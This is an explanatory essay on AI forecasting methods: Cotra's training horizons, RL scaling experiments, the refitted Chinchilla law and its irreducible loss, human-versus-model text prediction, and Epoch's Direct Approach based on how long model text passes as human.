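There is also a theoretical reason to think Cotra's proportional rule underestimates how quickly training requirements grow with horizon length. The forum discussion *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?* notes that mathematical bounds for simple learning agents often contain the horizon raised to a power. One bound limits an agent's regret, the reward it loses while learning, to an amount proportional to L^(3/2) × √T, where L is the horizon and T is the number of time steps. Dividing by T gives the average regret per step, and T must grow as the cube of L to keep that average constant. But such a bound describes the worst case, and practical training may do far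 better.

### The first experiment

Hilton, Tang and Schulman, three researchers at OpenAI, made the first direct measurement in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They wanted to know whether the regularities of language-model training also hold when a model learns from rewards.

The experiment first required a way to measure performance. Reinforcement learning generally has no equivalent of cross-entropy loss, and game scores don't rise evenly with skill. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns one point for each enemy and ten for finishing the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but little more to score 15 or 20.

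Their solution was to use compute itself as the scale. The intrinsic performance of a model is the least compute with which a model of any size in the same family could reach the same score. If the cheapest run that reaches 15 points takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, then every model that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, including one whose developers spent ten times as much. On this scale the learning curves became regular, and followed

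I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters, E the number of interactions with the environment, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. Kaplan and colleagues had found essentially the same law for language models, with loss on the left-hand side. It held in three video games, in a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and in a toy environment, once the researchers had excluded the beginning of training.

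They built the toy environment to test the effect of horizon length. At each step, an agent sees a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and names it. The agent immediately gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The next digit is random, so the agent's answer doesn't affect which digits come later.

The researchers then made the learning algorithm behave as if answers did have later effects. It credited each reward to the answer that earned it and also to earlier answers, with a weight that shrank by a factor of γ for each step back:

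γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

Here h is the horizon length in steps, which ranged from 1 to 256 in the experiment. At h = 1, γ is zero and only the answer to a given digit gets credit for it. At h = 256, γ is 0.992, and hundreds of earlier, unrelated answers also get some credit. This misplaced credit is noise, with variance proportional to γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, which equals (h + 1/h − 2)/4. For large h, the variance grows in proportion to the horizon.

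An algorithm can average out noise by using more data. If the variance doubles, twice as many samples restore the original precision. The theory therefore predicts

samples needed = a + b × h

where a is the data the task needs anyway and b × h is the price of the misplaced credit. Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions each network took to reach 99% accuracy, and the counts followed this straight line closely, though less well for short horizons and large networks. At the very shortest horizons, the number of interactions even fell as h rose, which they put down to imperfect training settings.

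A longer horizon mostly shifted the relationship between compute and the best model size towards higher compute, changing its coefficient but leaving its exponent roughly the same. The fitted exponent fell from 0.80 at h = 1 to 0.66 at h = 256, but the researchers attributed this mainly to the larger networks not having trained for long enough at long horizons.

### What the toy result supports

In Cotra's formula, the horizon H multiplies training compute and has no effect on α, the exponent that links data to model size. The experiment's results fit that structure when the horizon is long enough for b × h to be much larger than a, but they show that the formula needs correcting at shorter horizons. In *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a discussion of the paper, Hilton explained that training should require less compute than a simple proportional rule implies, because part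 of the data requirement does not depend on the horizon.

If the fixed part of a task requires as much data as 100 seconds of horizon, lengthening the horizon from one second to a million multiplies the data requirement by about 10,000 instead of a million. In the toy environment, the fixed part seems to have been equivalent to roughly 100 steps of horizon. The fitted equations imply that the compute at which a half-million-parameter network is the best choice was only about four times higher at h = 256 than at h = 1. Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact fitted values, and nobody has measured the fixed part for a task like research.

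The toy task leaves out most of what makes long tasks hard. The agent labels random digits, so looking further ahead never helps it, but someone running a three-month project has to look ahead. The agent also gets feedback at every step, so it never has to find a rare success by chance or work through a series of easier tasks first. Hilton noted that sparse rewards, which Cotra's effective horizon also covers, might raise the requirement again.

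The comparison between environments is less controlled but closer to real problems. Dota 2 and the digit task with h = 1 had similar exponents, but a network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. So multipliers of the size Cotra assumed do occur. Dota 2's longer horizon is a plausible cause, though the two tasks differ in many other ways.

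The experiment is much less informative about α. Across the environments, the best model size grew as compute to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. Since training compute is proportional to N × E, these powers correspond to α between 1.5 and 0.25. Cotra's 0.8 lies inside that range, but when the relationship is extended from ten million parameters to her 3 × 10¹⁴, the two ends of the range give data requirements about nine orders of magnitude apart, a gap as wide as her whole range of horizons. Hilton and colleagues thought that careful measurement might give α = 1 everywhere, but called their evidence inconclusive.

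### Cotra's 2022 update

Cotra had moved her forecast earlier before the paper appeared. In August 2022 she put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median was about 2040, ten years earlier than her 2020 median.

She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was that she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research, but now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research itself. If human researchers would need ten years to produce an AI scientist, and models that automated AI research made them ten times as fast, they would need only one. A model that works in one field can be smaller, and AI research suits short-horizon training, partly because there is so much code to learn from.

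The second reason, which followed from the first, was that a system that speeds up AI research might not need to learn as efficiently as a person, and its successors could acquire that ability later. Her case for long horizons had rested on meta-learning, and she had seen little evidence since 2020 that it could be trained with little compute. EfficientZero, for example, needed about two hours of play to learn how an Atari game behaves, which she guessed a person could work out in 15 to 60 seconds.

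Third, she gave explicit weight to a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second instead of the short-horizon anchor's median of 32 seconds.

She did not say how many years each change moved her forecast, but her 2020 assumptions allow a rough estimate. She assumed that cheaper chips, better algorithms and growing budgets would together multiply the available compute by about 2.5 a year after 2025, so one order of magnitude would take about 2.6 years. Moving from the median medium horizon, 8.8 hours, to the median short one cuts the compute required by three orders of magnitude, or nearly eight years of growth. Correcting the 2020 price of compute, which she had overestimated almost tenfold, accounts for between two and three years by the same estimate. She never moved all her weight to short horizons, so eight years overstates the effect of the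 shorter horizon. Still, the change of target and the shorter horizon that came with it probably account for much of the shift, and neither was based on a new measurement of horizon length.

Some readers doubted the lower bar. They argued that AI research also depends on experiments, which take computing time no matter how quickly someone thinks of them, so replacing the researchers might speed up the research much less than tenfold.

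Hoffmann and colleagues had shown in 2022 that developers could get a lower loss from the same compute by training smaller models on more data. Cotra counted this as a reason for later dates, because she set the model's size by reference to the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. A reader in the same discussion objected that a discovery that makes training more efficient can hardly delay AI. Both inferences are valid, but they use different bridge assumptions. Cotra held the model's size fixed, which raises the compute requirement, while the reader's objection holds the loss fixed, which lowers it.

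### Davidson's takeoff model

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of how quickly AI would go from automating some work to automating all of it. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes the model as an extension of biological anchors and defines AGI as AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The research grantmaker Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published Davidson's report, in which he measures progress in effective compute.

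The horizon enters Davidson's model through the training requirement, which he set at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, in line with Cotra's work. Users can change this number. If they think the effective horizon is a thousand times shorter, with everything else the same, they divide the requirement by a thousand. Cotra's median model needs 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon, so Davidson's figure corresponds to a horizon of nearly two days for that model. One early user preferred 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is too little for Cotra's median model even with a one-second horizon, and so implies a smaller or more efficient model as well.

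A second input was how many times as much compute AI would need to do all cognitive tasks as to do a fifth of them. Its default was 10⁴. If the harder tasks differed from the easier ones only in how long feedback takes to arrive, that would correspond to lengthening the horizon from one minute to one week.

### Two measures called a horizon

Since 2025, "time horizon" has usually meant METR's task time horizon, which is also measured in seconds and hours. David Rein of METR said in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that the tasks used to measure it take people from a few seconds to eight or ten hours.

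| | Effective horizon length | Task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A training problem | A finished model |
| What the time refers to | Experience the model needs for one useful training signal | How long people take over tasks the model can do |
| Role in a forecast | Multiplies the cost of training | Shows what a model can do, as a trend to extend |

The task time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the model works. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's main developers explains this distinction and says that models usually finish much faster than humans. The note gives a time horizon of around four hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

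A model can have a long task time horizon and a short effective horizon. For example, a developer might train a model almost entirely on next-word prediction and single steps of reasoning, with feedback in seconds, and find that it can chain those steps together to finish a four-hour programming job. Conversely, a developer could spend heavily on month-long training episodes and end up with a small model that fails at ten-minute tasks. The two horizons would have to match only if practising long tasks from start to finish were the only way to learn them.

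Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective overlooks this distinction. It explains Cotra's horizons as the length of time over which an AI must be able to plan. It then observes that, by METR's results, existing systems do most tasks that take people seconds and are approaching tasks that take a day, and concludes that "the 'seconds' anchor is ruled out". The conclusion doesn't follow, because Cotra's short-horizon anchor proposes that a roughly brain-sized model would be transformative if it learned from signals that arrive within seconds or minutes, not that AI able to do seconds-long tasks would transform the world.

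To refute that, someone would have to train such a model and find that it falls short. At a one-second horizon, the median version takes 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. The retrospective cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. At that rate, a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly a ninth of the amount required.

If anything, METR's results mildly favour short training horizons, because the models that now finish hours-long tasks began with pretraining, which gives feedback at every token. The evidence is weak because developers also train these models on longer tasks, and outsiders do not know how much of the learning comes from that stage.

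The retrospective gives better reasons for doubting that AGI will need a horizon of years. It points out that people can split most projects into pieces that take less than a year, and Cotra also thought splitting tasks was one way developers could shorten a training horizon.

It adds that the choice between horizons hardly matters next to the growth of compute, but that depends on how fast compute grows. The medians of Cotra's short and medium anchors are about three and a half orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take nine years to cover at the growth rate she assumed after 2025. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Astral Codex Ten cites from Epoch AI, it would take a little over three years.

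## The floor of the loss curve and the meaning of human-level loss

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach replaced the training horizon with loss. Forecasting from loss requires knowing the lowest possible loss and the loss that corresponds to human ability. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the lowest possible loss, but nobody has a good estimate of human-level loss, partly because people use that term for two very different things.

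### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann and colleagues described a language model's loss at the end of pretraining with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss that comes from limited training.

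For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two reducible terms are

A/N^α = 406.4 / 4,868 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7 / 2,517 ≈ 0.163

Chinchilla's reducible loss is therefore about 0.25 nats per token, out of a total of 1.94. If the law is right, unlimited further scaling would only lower the model's perplexity from 6.9 to 5.4.

The law also implies that when training compute, C ≈ 6ND, is split optimally between parameters and tokens, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.154). Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

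### How the floor was fitted, and refitted

No training run reaches E, so it has to be estimated from how the loss curve flattens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and searched for the five constants that best matched the final losses. They measured error with the Huber loss, which squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. Because such a search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, they started it from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

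The runs had losses between about 2 and 5 nats, so the estimate of E lies below every one of them.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues at Epoch AI found that the published constants did not fit the data well (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). They recovered 245 of the runs from a scatter plot in the original paper. They read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss from the dot's colour, to within about 0.01 nats.

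They traced the poor fit to two mistakes. First, the paper rounded the fitted value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because β is an exponent on a very large number, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the search stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the error over all runs instead of adding it up, which made the numbers so small that the software treated the remaining improvements as negligible. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

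The original paper's results had already given reason to doubt its fitted formula. The paper put the exponent for how model size should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. The formula also implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the paper's two other methods. The refitted formula gives about 20.

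| | Published | Refitted | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Chinchilla's total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 | |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.16 | |

The last two rows are calculated from the constants above them. The total loss barely changes, because both formulas have to fit roughly the same data, but the reducible part falls by more than a third. Correcting the rounding alone would lower it only to 0.23, so most of the change comes from running the fit to completion. Under the refitted law, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times as much compute, instead of 90 times.

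The gap between the two laws' predictions also widens with scale. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and 100 times its data, the published constants predict a loss of 1.75 and the refitted ones 1.85, which is more than twice the gap at Chinchilla's scale.

### Why E is hard to pin down

The new estimate's standard error of 0.03 covers only the noise in the data, not the possibility that the formula is wrong. The estimate also depends on which runs are included. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs, 2% of the total, that had very little data for their size, because the formula could not match their high losses. Including them raises the floor, E, to 1.89, an increase of more than twice its standard error.

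Well above the floor, a loss curve that falls steeply toward a high floor looks much like one that falls gently toward a low floor. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-constant formula in the usual way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread arises because the usual search misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75.

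All of those fits use the Chinchilla formula, and the choice of formula matters too. The law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 has no constant term, so the loss it predicts approaches zero. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law that combines features of both formulas. On one set of runs, that law's error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two did about equally well on the most distant points. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed some curvature that their Chinchilla formula ignores, because the smallest runs led to different projections from the largest ones.

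Even a perfect fit would give the floor for only one tokenizer and one mixture of text. E is measured per token, and tokens with more characters are harder to predict. A floor of 1.69 nats per token equals 0.61 bits per character if tokens average four characters, and 0.49 if they average five. That difference is larger than the change from the refit, so a value of E from one family of models does not apply directly to another.

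Chinchilla's training text was 45% web pages from a collection called MassiveWeb and 30% books, with the rest from news, other web pages, Wikipedia and a little computer code. Some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on separate collections, its loss was 0.34 bits per byte for code, 0.67 for general web text, 0.87 for film subtitles and 1.11 for a set of mathematics problems. (In plain English text, a byte is one character.) A developer who trains on more code will get a lower loss, and a lower floor, even if the model is no better.

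### Recent estimates of the entropy of text

Measuring the entropy of text with a strong model would avoid the curve-fitting but always give an upper bound, because a model's loss is the entropy plus the loss added by its own errors.

In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to do this for 925 short stories from Reddit and got 2.56 nats per token. That is well above both estimates of E, even though Llama is a much later model than Chinchilla. Fiction is hard to predict, and Llama has a different tokenizer. The same team found lower values for children's stories and higher ones for modern poetry, so English has no single entropy that E could equal.

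A given kind of text may not have a single entropy value, because the value depends on how much of the text the predictor has already seen. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) gave four fairly small models increasing amounts of context and measured the loss on the next character. On web text, the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Wikipedia articles behaved similarly, while poems seemed to reach a plateau. Hilberg's old conjecture is that the entropy per character keeps falling towards zero as the context grows. The web results are compatible with that, though the decline is much slower than earlier data had suggested.

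In the Chinchilla law, E can therefore at best be the entropy of text given as much context as fits in the models' context window, so a longer window lowers the floor.

### If E is not the entropy

Hoffmann and colleagues justify reading E as the entropy of text by splitting the loss into three parts: the loss of an ideal predictor, the extra loss of the best possible model with N parameters, and the further loss from training that model on only D tokens. The fitted value of E equals the first part only if the other two shrink to zero along the curves assumed for them, because any portion of them that shrinks too slowly to notice is included in E.

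Suppose some web pages list large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. An ideal predictor would factor each number and predict every digit of the factors. Those digits are noise to a model that cannot factor, and if none of the 400 models could, the fit would count all of that noise as irreducible loss. The same would happen with a subtle argument whose conclusion only a far better model could work out.

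In that case the true floor is lower than E, and a model that seems to have almost nothing left to learn may still have a good deal to learn, possibly including what matters most for hard intellectual work. The true entropy could also be higher than E, in which case the curve has to flatten earlier than the law predicts, and the last stretch of compute will reduce loss by less than a forecaster expects.

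The uncertainty in E is large compared with the reducible loss that remains. With the same text and tokenizer, a model with a loss of 1.85 has 0.16 nats left to remove if E is 1.69, but only 0.03 if E is 1.82. This doesn't matter to someone looking only at total loss, but it is a serious problem for a forecast that starts from reducible loss, as Epoch AI's Direct Approach does when it sets a bound on the compute required.

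### How well people predict text

"Human-level loss" sometimes means the loss people get when they predict the next piece of text, as a language model does. Efforts to measure this go back to Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). Shannon wanted to estimate the entropy of English and used people as stand-ins for an ideal predictor.

In Shannon's experiment, the subject saw the beginning of a passage and guessed the next letter or space until the guess was right. The experimenter recorded the number of guesses. In one passage of 102 characters, the subject got 79 right on the first guess and 8 on the second. For the main test, Shannon took 100 samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

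A person's guesses show which letter they think is most likely, but not how much more likely, so they give only a range for the entropy. For example, if the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right the other 20%, every letter could be an 80–20 choice, which would make the entropy 0.72 bits per letter. The person could also be certain of 60% of the letters and face an even choice on the rest, which would make it 0.4 bits. Shannon proved general versions of these two bounds, which came to 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter with 100 letters of context.

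This range is a poor standard for judging machines, though people often treat it as the human score. At 4.5 characters per token, it corresponds to a perplexity anywhere from 6.5 to 58. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* notes that a statistical model from 1996 already reached 1.22 bits per character, which is inside the range, and attributes the uncertainty to the human benchmark rather than the models. If Shannon's upper bound marked human level, machines would have reached it before modern language models existed.

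A more direct comparison needs people and models to predict the same tokens of the same text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two such experiments on web pages.

In one experiment, 60 people worked through random passages, guessed the most likely next token at each point, and saw the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice seemed to help little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

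Models are trained to assign probabilities to all possible next tokens, not just to name the most likely one, so the other experiment estimated people's perplexity. People can't assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but they can judge how much more likely one token is than another. If someone thinks the true next word, "rain", is twice as likely as "snow" and four times as likely as "hail", and rules out everything else, their probability for "rain" must be 1/(1 + ½ + ¼), or 57%. The researchers showed each participant a passage and two candidates, the true next token and one drawn from GPT-2 small, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used a scoring rule that rewarded honest comparisons, and weighted the answers to account for how GPT-2 had picked the alternatives. People's estimated perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters.

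The exact margin is not very reliable. Participants could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and poorly calibrated people do badly on perplexity however much they know about language. Tokens are also unnatural units for people, and when Shlegeris and colleagues kept only the tokens that are whole words, the gap in the guessing game narrowed considerably. Nor had any participant trained for years, as a chess professional does. On the other hand, the method tends to understate perplexity, which makes people look better than they are. An earlier study by other researchers also found a similar result using a podcast transcript, with people guessing the next word correctly 28% of the time and GPT-2 36%. It is unclear whether an expert could beat the smallest models, but it seems unlikely that anyone could close the gap with GPT-3.

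The gap has since grown wide enough to cause problems for psychologists. People read predictable words faster, and researchers use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. Until about 2022, better models produced estimates that matched reading times more closely. According to Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, the relationship has reversed because the newest models predict words that no ordinary reader would.

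They give two main reasons why models predict text better than people do. Models retain far more from their training text than people do from their reading. A child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. A model can therefore predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which many readers cannot. Models also have access to the whole of the current text, so they can easily retrieve a minor character's name from many pages back. Both advantages improve prediction, but they do not make a model a good engineer or lawyer.

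### Why no loss value marks human ability

The other meaning of "human-level loss" is a loss low enough to imply that a model can do what people do. Forecasters need this threshold, but the prediction experiments cannot provide it. As Shlegeris and colleagues point out, people wrote more coherently than GPT-2 even though they were worse at predicting text. Writing well requires only one good continuation, while predicting well requires spreading probability sensibly over every continuation an author might have chosen, including dull or misspelt ones.

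The two meanings of human-level loss are easy to confuse. After GPT-3 came out, a human perplexity of 12 circulated next to GPT-3's 20.5, suggesting that people were still well ahead. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 study whose participants rated how human various sentences sounded but didn't predict any text. The study's researchers fitted a curve relating several weak models' ratings to their perplexities, then extended it far beyond the data to the rating that human sentences received. The result was a guess at the perplexity a model would need for its writing to pass as human, but readers took it for a measurement of how well people predict text.

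In theory, a model with no reducible loss would produce text with the same statistics as human text, so no judge could tell them apart. But it would have to imitate every author in the training data on every subject, which is far more than any individual can do. A useful threshold would have to lie somewhere between the loss people score when they predict text and the irreducible floor, and the loss curve doesn't show where. The threshold probably also differs between a customer service reply and a mathematical proof. The Direct Approach treats the threshold as a matter of how close to indistinguishable from human text a model's output has to be. Whether learning to predict people can also take a model beyond human ability is a separate dispute.

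The two meanings of "human-level" are far apart. These experiments suggest that models like GPT-2, which dates from 2019, already predicted web text about as well as people or better. Yet in 2020, Cotra judged GPT-3 much less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues could still name a set of math problems on which some people beat the best language models.

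A forecaster who assumed that a model reaches human-level ability when it predicts text as well as people do would have been badly wrong. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and it predicted text far better than people. Under that assumption, the compute needed for human-level AI was already available in 2020 and was roughly eleven orders of magnitude less than the median requirement in Cotra's report.

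## 2023: Epoch's bound from indistinguishable text

In 2021 Matthew Barnett, later a researcher at Epoch AI, extended the trend in language models' perplexity until it crossed estimates of the human level. His later post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, explains that this was flawed because he had roughly equated human level with the entropy of text, and under the Chinchilla law no finite amount of compute reduces the loss to that entropy. The threshold had to be slightly above it, and he needed a way to decide how far.

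Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, measure that distance by how much of a model's writing a judge must read before recognising it as a machine's. Epoch AI named the method the Direct Approach because it works from a scaling law without relying on biology. Cotra had considered extrapolating the "impressiveness" of AI systems in 2020, but objected that nobody could say what the vertical axis of such a chart would measure. The Direct Approach uses a number of tokens as the unit for that axis.

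### Indistinguishability as a test of competence

The premise is that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. Barnett argues that any defect in the model's competence would be a difference that a judge could use to tell their work apart.

A system can have expert ability without behaving like a human expert. For example, a Go program can be stronger than any person and still play moves that no person would. Copying experts is one way to get expert ability, though probably not the one that needs the least compute, so the compute needed for a good enough copy is an upper bound on the compute needed for the ability.

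Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance at a task as the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert. A sample might be a chess move or a token of text. If a chess model has a k-performance of 250 moves with a grandmaster as the judge, the grandmaster usually can't tell from one game whether the opponent was a machine, because most games end well before 250 moves. The model therefore probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

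Epoch AI chose scientific research as the task for transformative AI and reduced it to writing papers. Barnett thought this simplification might be tolerable because a really good, non-fraudulent paper presumably came from a process that also did the other steps of research. Epoch AI estimated the average paper's length at about 5,600 tokens.

### Deriving k-performance

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human author and the model each are to write any given token next. The judge starts at even odds and multiplies them, at every token, by the ratio of the two probabilities. Taking logs turns the multiplication into addition. Here is how the first three words of a passage might go, with invented probabilities:

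| Token | Human probability | Model probability | ln(model ÷ human) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| our | 0.020 | 0.010 | −0.693 | −0.288 |
| surprise | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.693 | 0.405 |

The running total fluctuates but drifts towards the correct answer over time. The judge stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which means odds of 9 to 1, or a running total of ±ln 9 (about 2.197).

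A judge who follows this rule is right about nine times in ten. If the test stops close to the threshold, the average total at the end, counted in the direction of the truth, is

0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758

By Wald's identity, a result from the statistics of sequential tests, this average equals the expected number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. The average evidence per token is the KL divergence between human and model, and if the fitted floor is the true entropy of text, the KL divergence is the reducible loss. So

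tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

Halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text over which the model can pass.

*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) had already shown that, for a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing machine-written text shrinks exponentially with the text's length, at a rate equal to the KL divergence. Barnett and Besiroglu combined this relation with a scaling law, so that an amount of compute implies a length of text.

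The derivation makes two approximations that matter later. First, tokens are not independent draws, since each depends on everything before it, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat language as stationary (its statistics do not drift along the text) and ergodic (one long enough sample reveals the overall averages). Under those conditions, a standard theorem gives the same formula. Second, the reducible loss measures the evidence in text that humans wrote, whereas k-performance concerns the evidence in text that the model wrote, and these amounts can differ. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an essay that explains the method, treats them as equal once the model is close enough to human.

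For Chinchilla, with a reducible loss of 0.25 nats, the formula gives about 7 tokens, so an ideal judge would distinguish its text from human text within half a sentence.

### The slowdown factor

No human judge is that good. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person updates in the right direction but more slowly, by a constant slowdown factor s:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + (log of the evidence) / s

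They offer a second picture that has the same average result, in which the judge notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence and weighs that part perfectly. Either way, the human judge needs s times as many tokens:

k-performance ≈ s × 1.76 / reducible loss

With a slowdown of 50, Chinchilla's 7 tokens become about 350, the length of a short blog post.

Oddly, the forecast requires less compute when people are worse at spotting machine text, because a given model then passes for human for longer. Some reduction is reasonable, since an ideal judge would identify a model from traces unrelated to ability, such as a slight overuse of semicolons. But a judge who misses 98% of the evidence may also miss signs of incompetence, so the premise gets weaker as the slowdown factor grows.

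Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would press a key to reveal a text one word at a time, and stop when they felt 90% sure whether people or a model had written it. The experimenters would let them practise until they were experienced, and would reward them for speed and for calibration, meaning being right about 90% of the time. The slowdown factor would be the number of tokens the volunteers needed divided by the number the ideal judge needed. Repeating the test with different kinds of text would show whether the factor is constant.

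Liu pointed out that to compute what an ideal judge would do, the experimenter needs the probability that a human source would write any given phrase, which is hard to estimate because many possible phrases never occur in the corpus. Liu suggested having people tell apart two language models instead, perhaps one model at two randomness settings, since the experimenter can calculate the probabilities for both. However, skill at telling two models apart might not carry over to telling models from people.

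Without the experiment, Epoch AI polled its own staff. Barnett also suggested estimating the slowdown from impressions of how long a model stays coherent. Someone who thinks Chinchilla reasons coherently over the length of a tweet but not a short blog post should estimate a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. One reader tried this with ChatGPT and got 25 to 75. However, this method relies on a judgement of how long the model stays coherent rather than a measurement of how long it goes undetected.

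Liu made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a machine. Players guessed correctly in 60–70% of trials after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens, which implies they gained between 0.01 and 0.03 nats of evidence per token. If the machine was GPT-4, an ideal judge should have gained 0.14 nats per token, which would put the slowdown between 5 and 14. However, the game used several models, and its players could ask questions, unlike the judge in the formula.

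Other evidence points the opposite way. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites a test in which people told GPT-3's news articles from human ones with 52% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3's reducible loss is about 0.31 nats per token by the published Chinchilla constants. If the articles averaged 300 tokens, an ideal judge would get more than 90 nats of evidence from each, while 52% accuracy corresponds to 0.08 nats. Liu's arithmetic then gives a slowdown factor above 1,000. These readers may have been untrained, whereas Barnett and Besiroglu had a trained expert in mind. Still, the two estimates are crude and differ by a factor of 100 or more, so the slowdown remains very uncertain.

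The slowdown may not be constant. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that a judge who was merely slow could notice this, estimate the factor and correct for it. He thought it more likely that people also make errors, treating some evidence as pointing to a human when it points to a machine. The survey supports this view. People tend to credit a text to a human when it is more grammatical and uses shorter words and more common word pairs, but human writing is actually less grammatical than machine writing and uses longer words and less common word pairs. Someone who relies on such cues becomes more confident in the wrong answer as the text gets longer, which no value of s can represent.

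### From a length of text to a training requirement

If a developer divides compute optimally between parameters and data, the published constants reduce to

reducible loss ≈ 1,070 / C^0.154

where C is training compute in FLOP. Suppose transformative AI must pass for human over 10,000 tokens, with a slowdown of 50. The ideal judge then needs 10,000 / 50 = 200 tokens, so the reducible loss must fall to 1.76 / 200, or 0.0088 nats. Solving for C gives about 1.3 × 10³³ FLOP, some two billion times as much as Chinchilla used.

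Because of the exponent, this answer is very sensitive to the required length. Doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 90, and a tenfold increase adds 6.5 orders of magnitude. The table gives the results for other values.

| Required length | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 50 | Slowdown 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²² |
| 10,000 tokens | 5 × 10³⁷ | 1.3 × 10³³ | 4 × 10²⁸ |
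| 100,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10³⁹ | 1.2 × 10³⁵ |

The compute requirement also depends on how confident the judge has to be, and nothing in the premise favours 90% over 99%. A judge who has to be 99% sure reads about 2.6 times as much before deciding as one who has to be 90% sure, which lowers the compute requirement for a given length by a factor of about 460.

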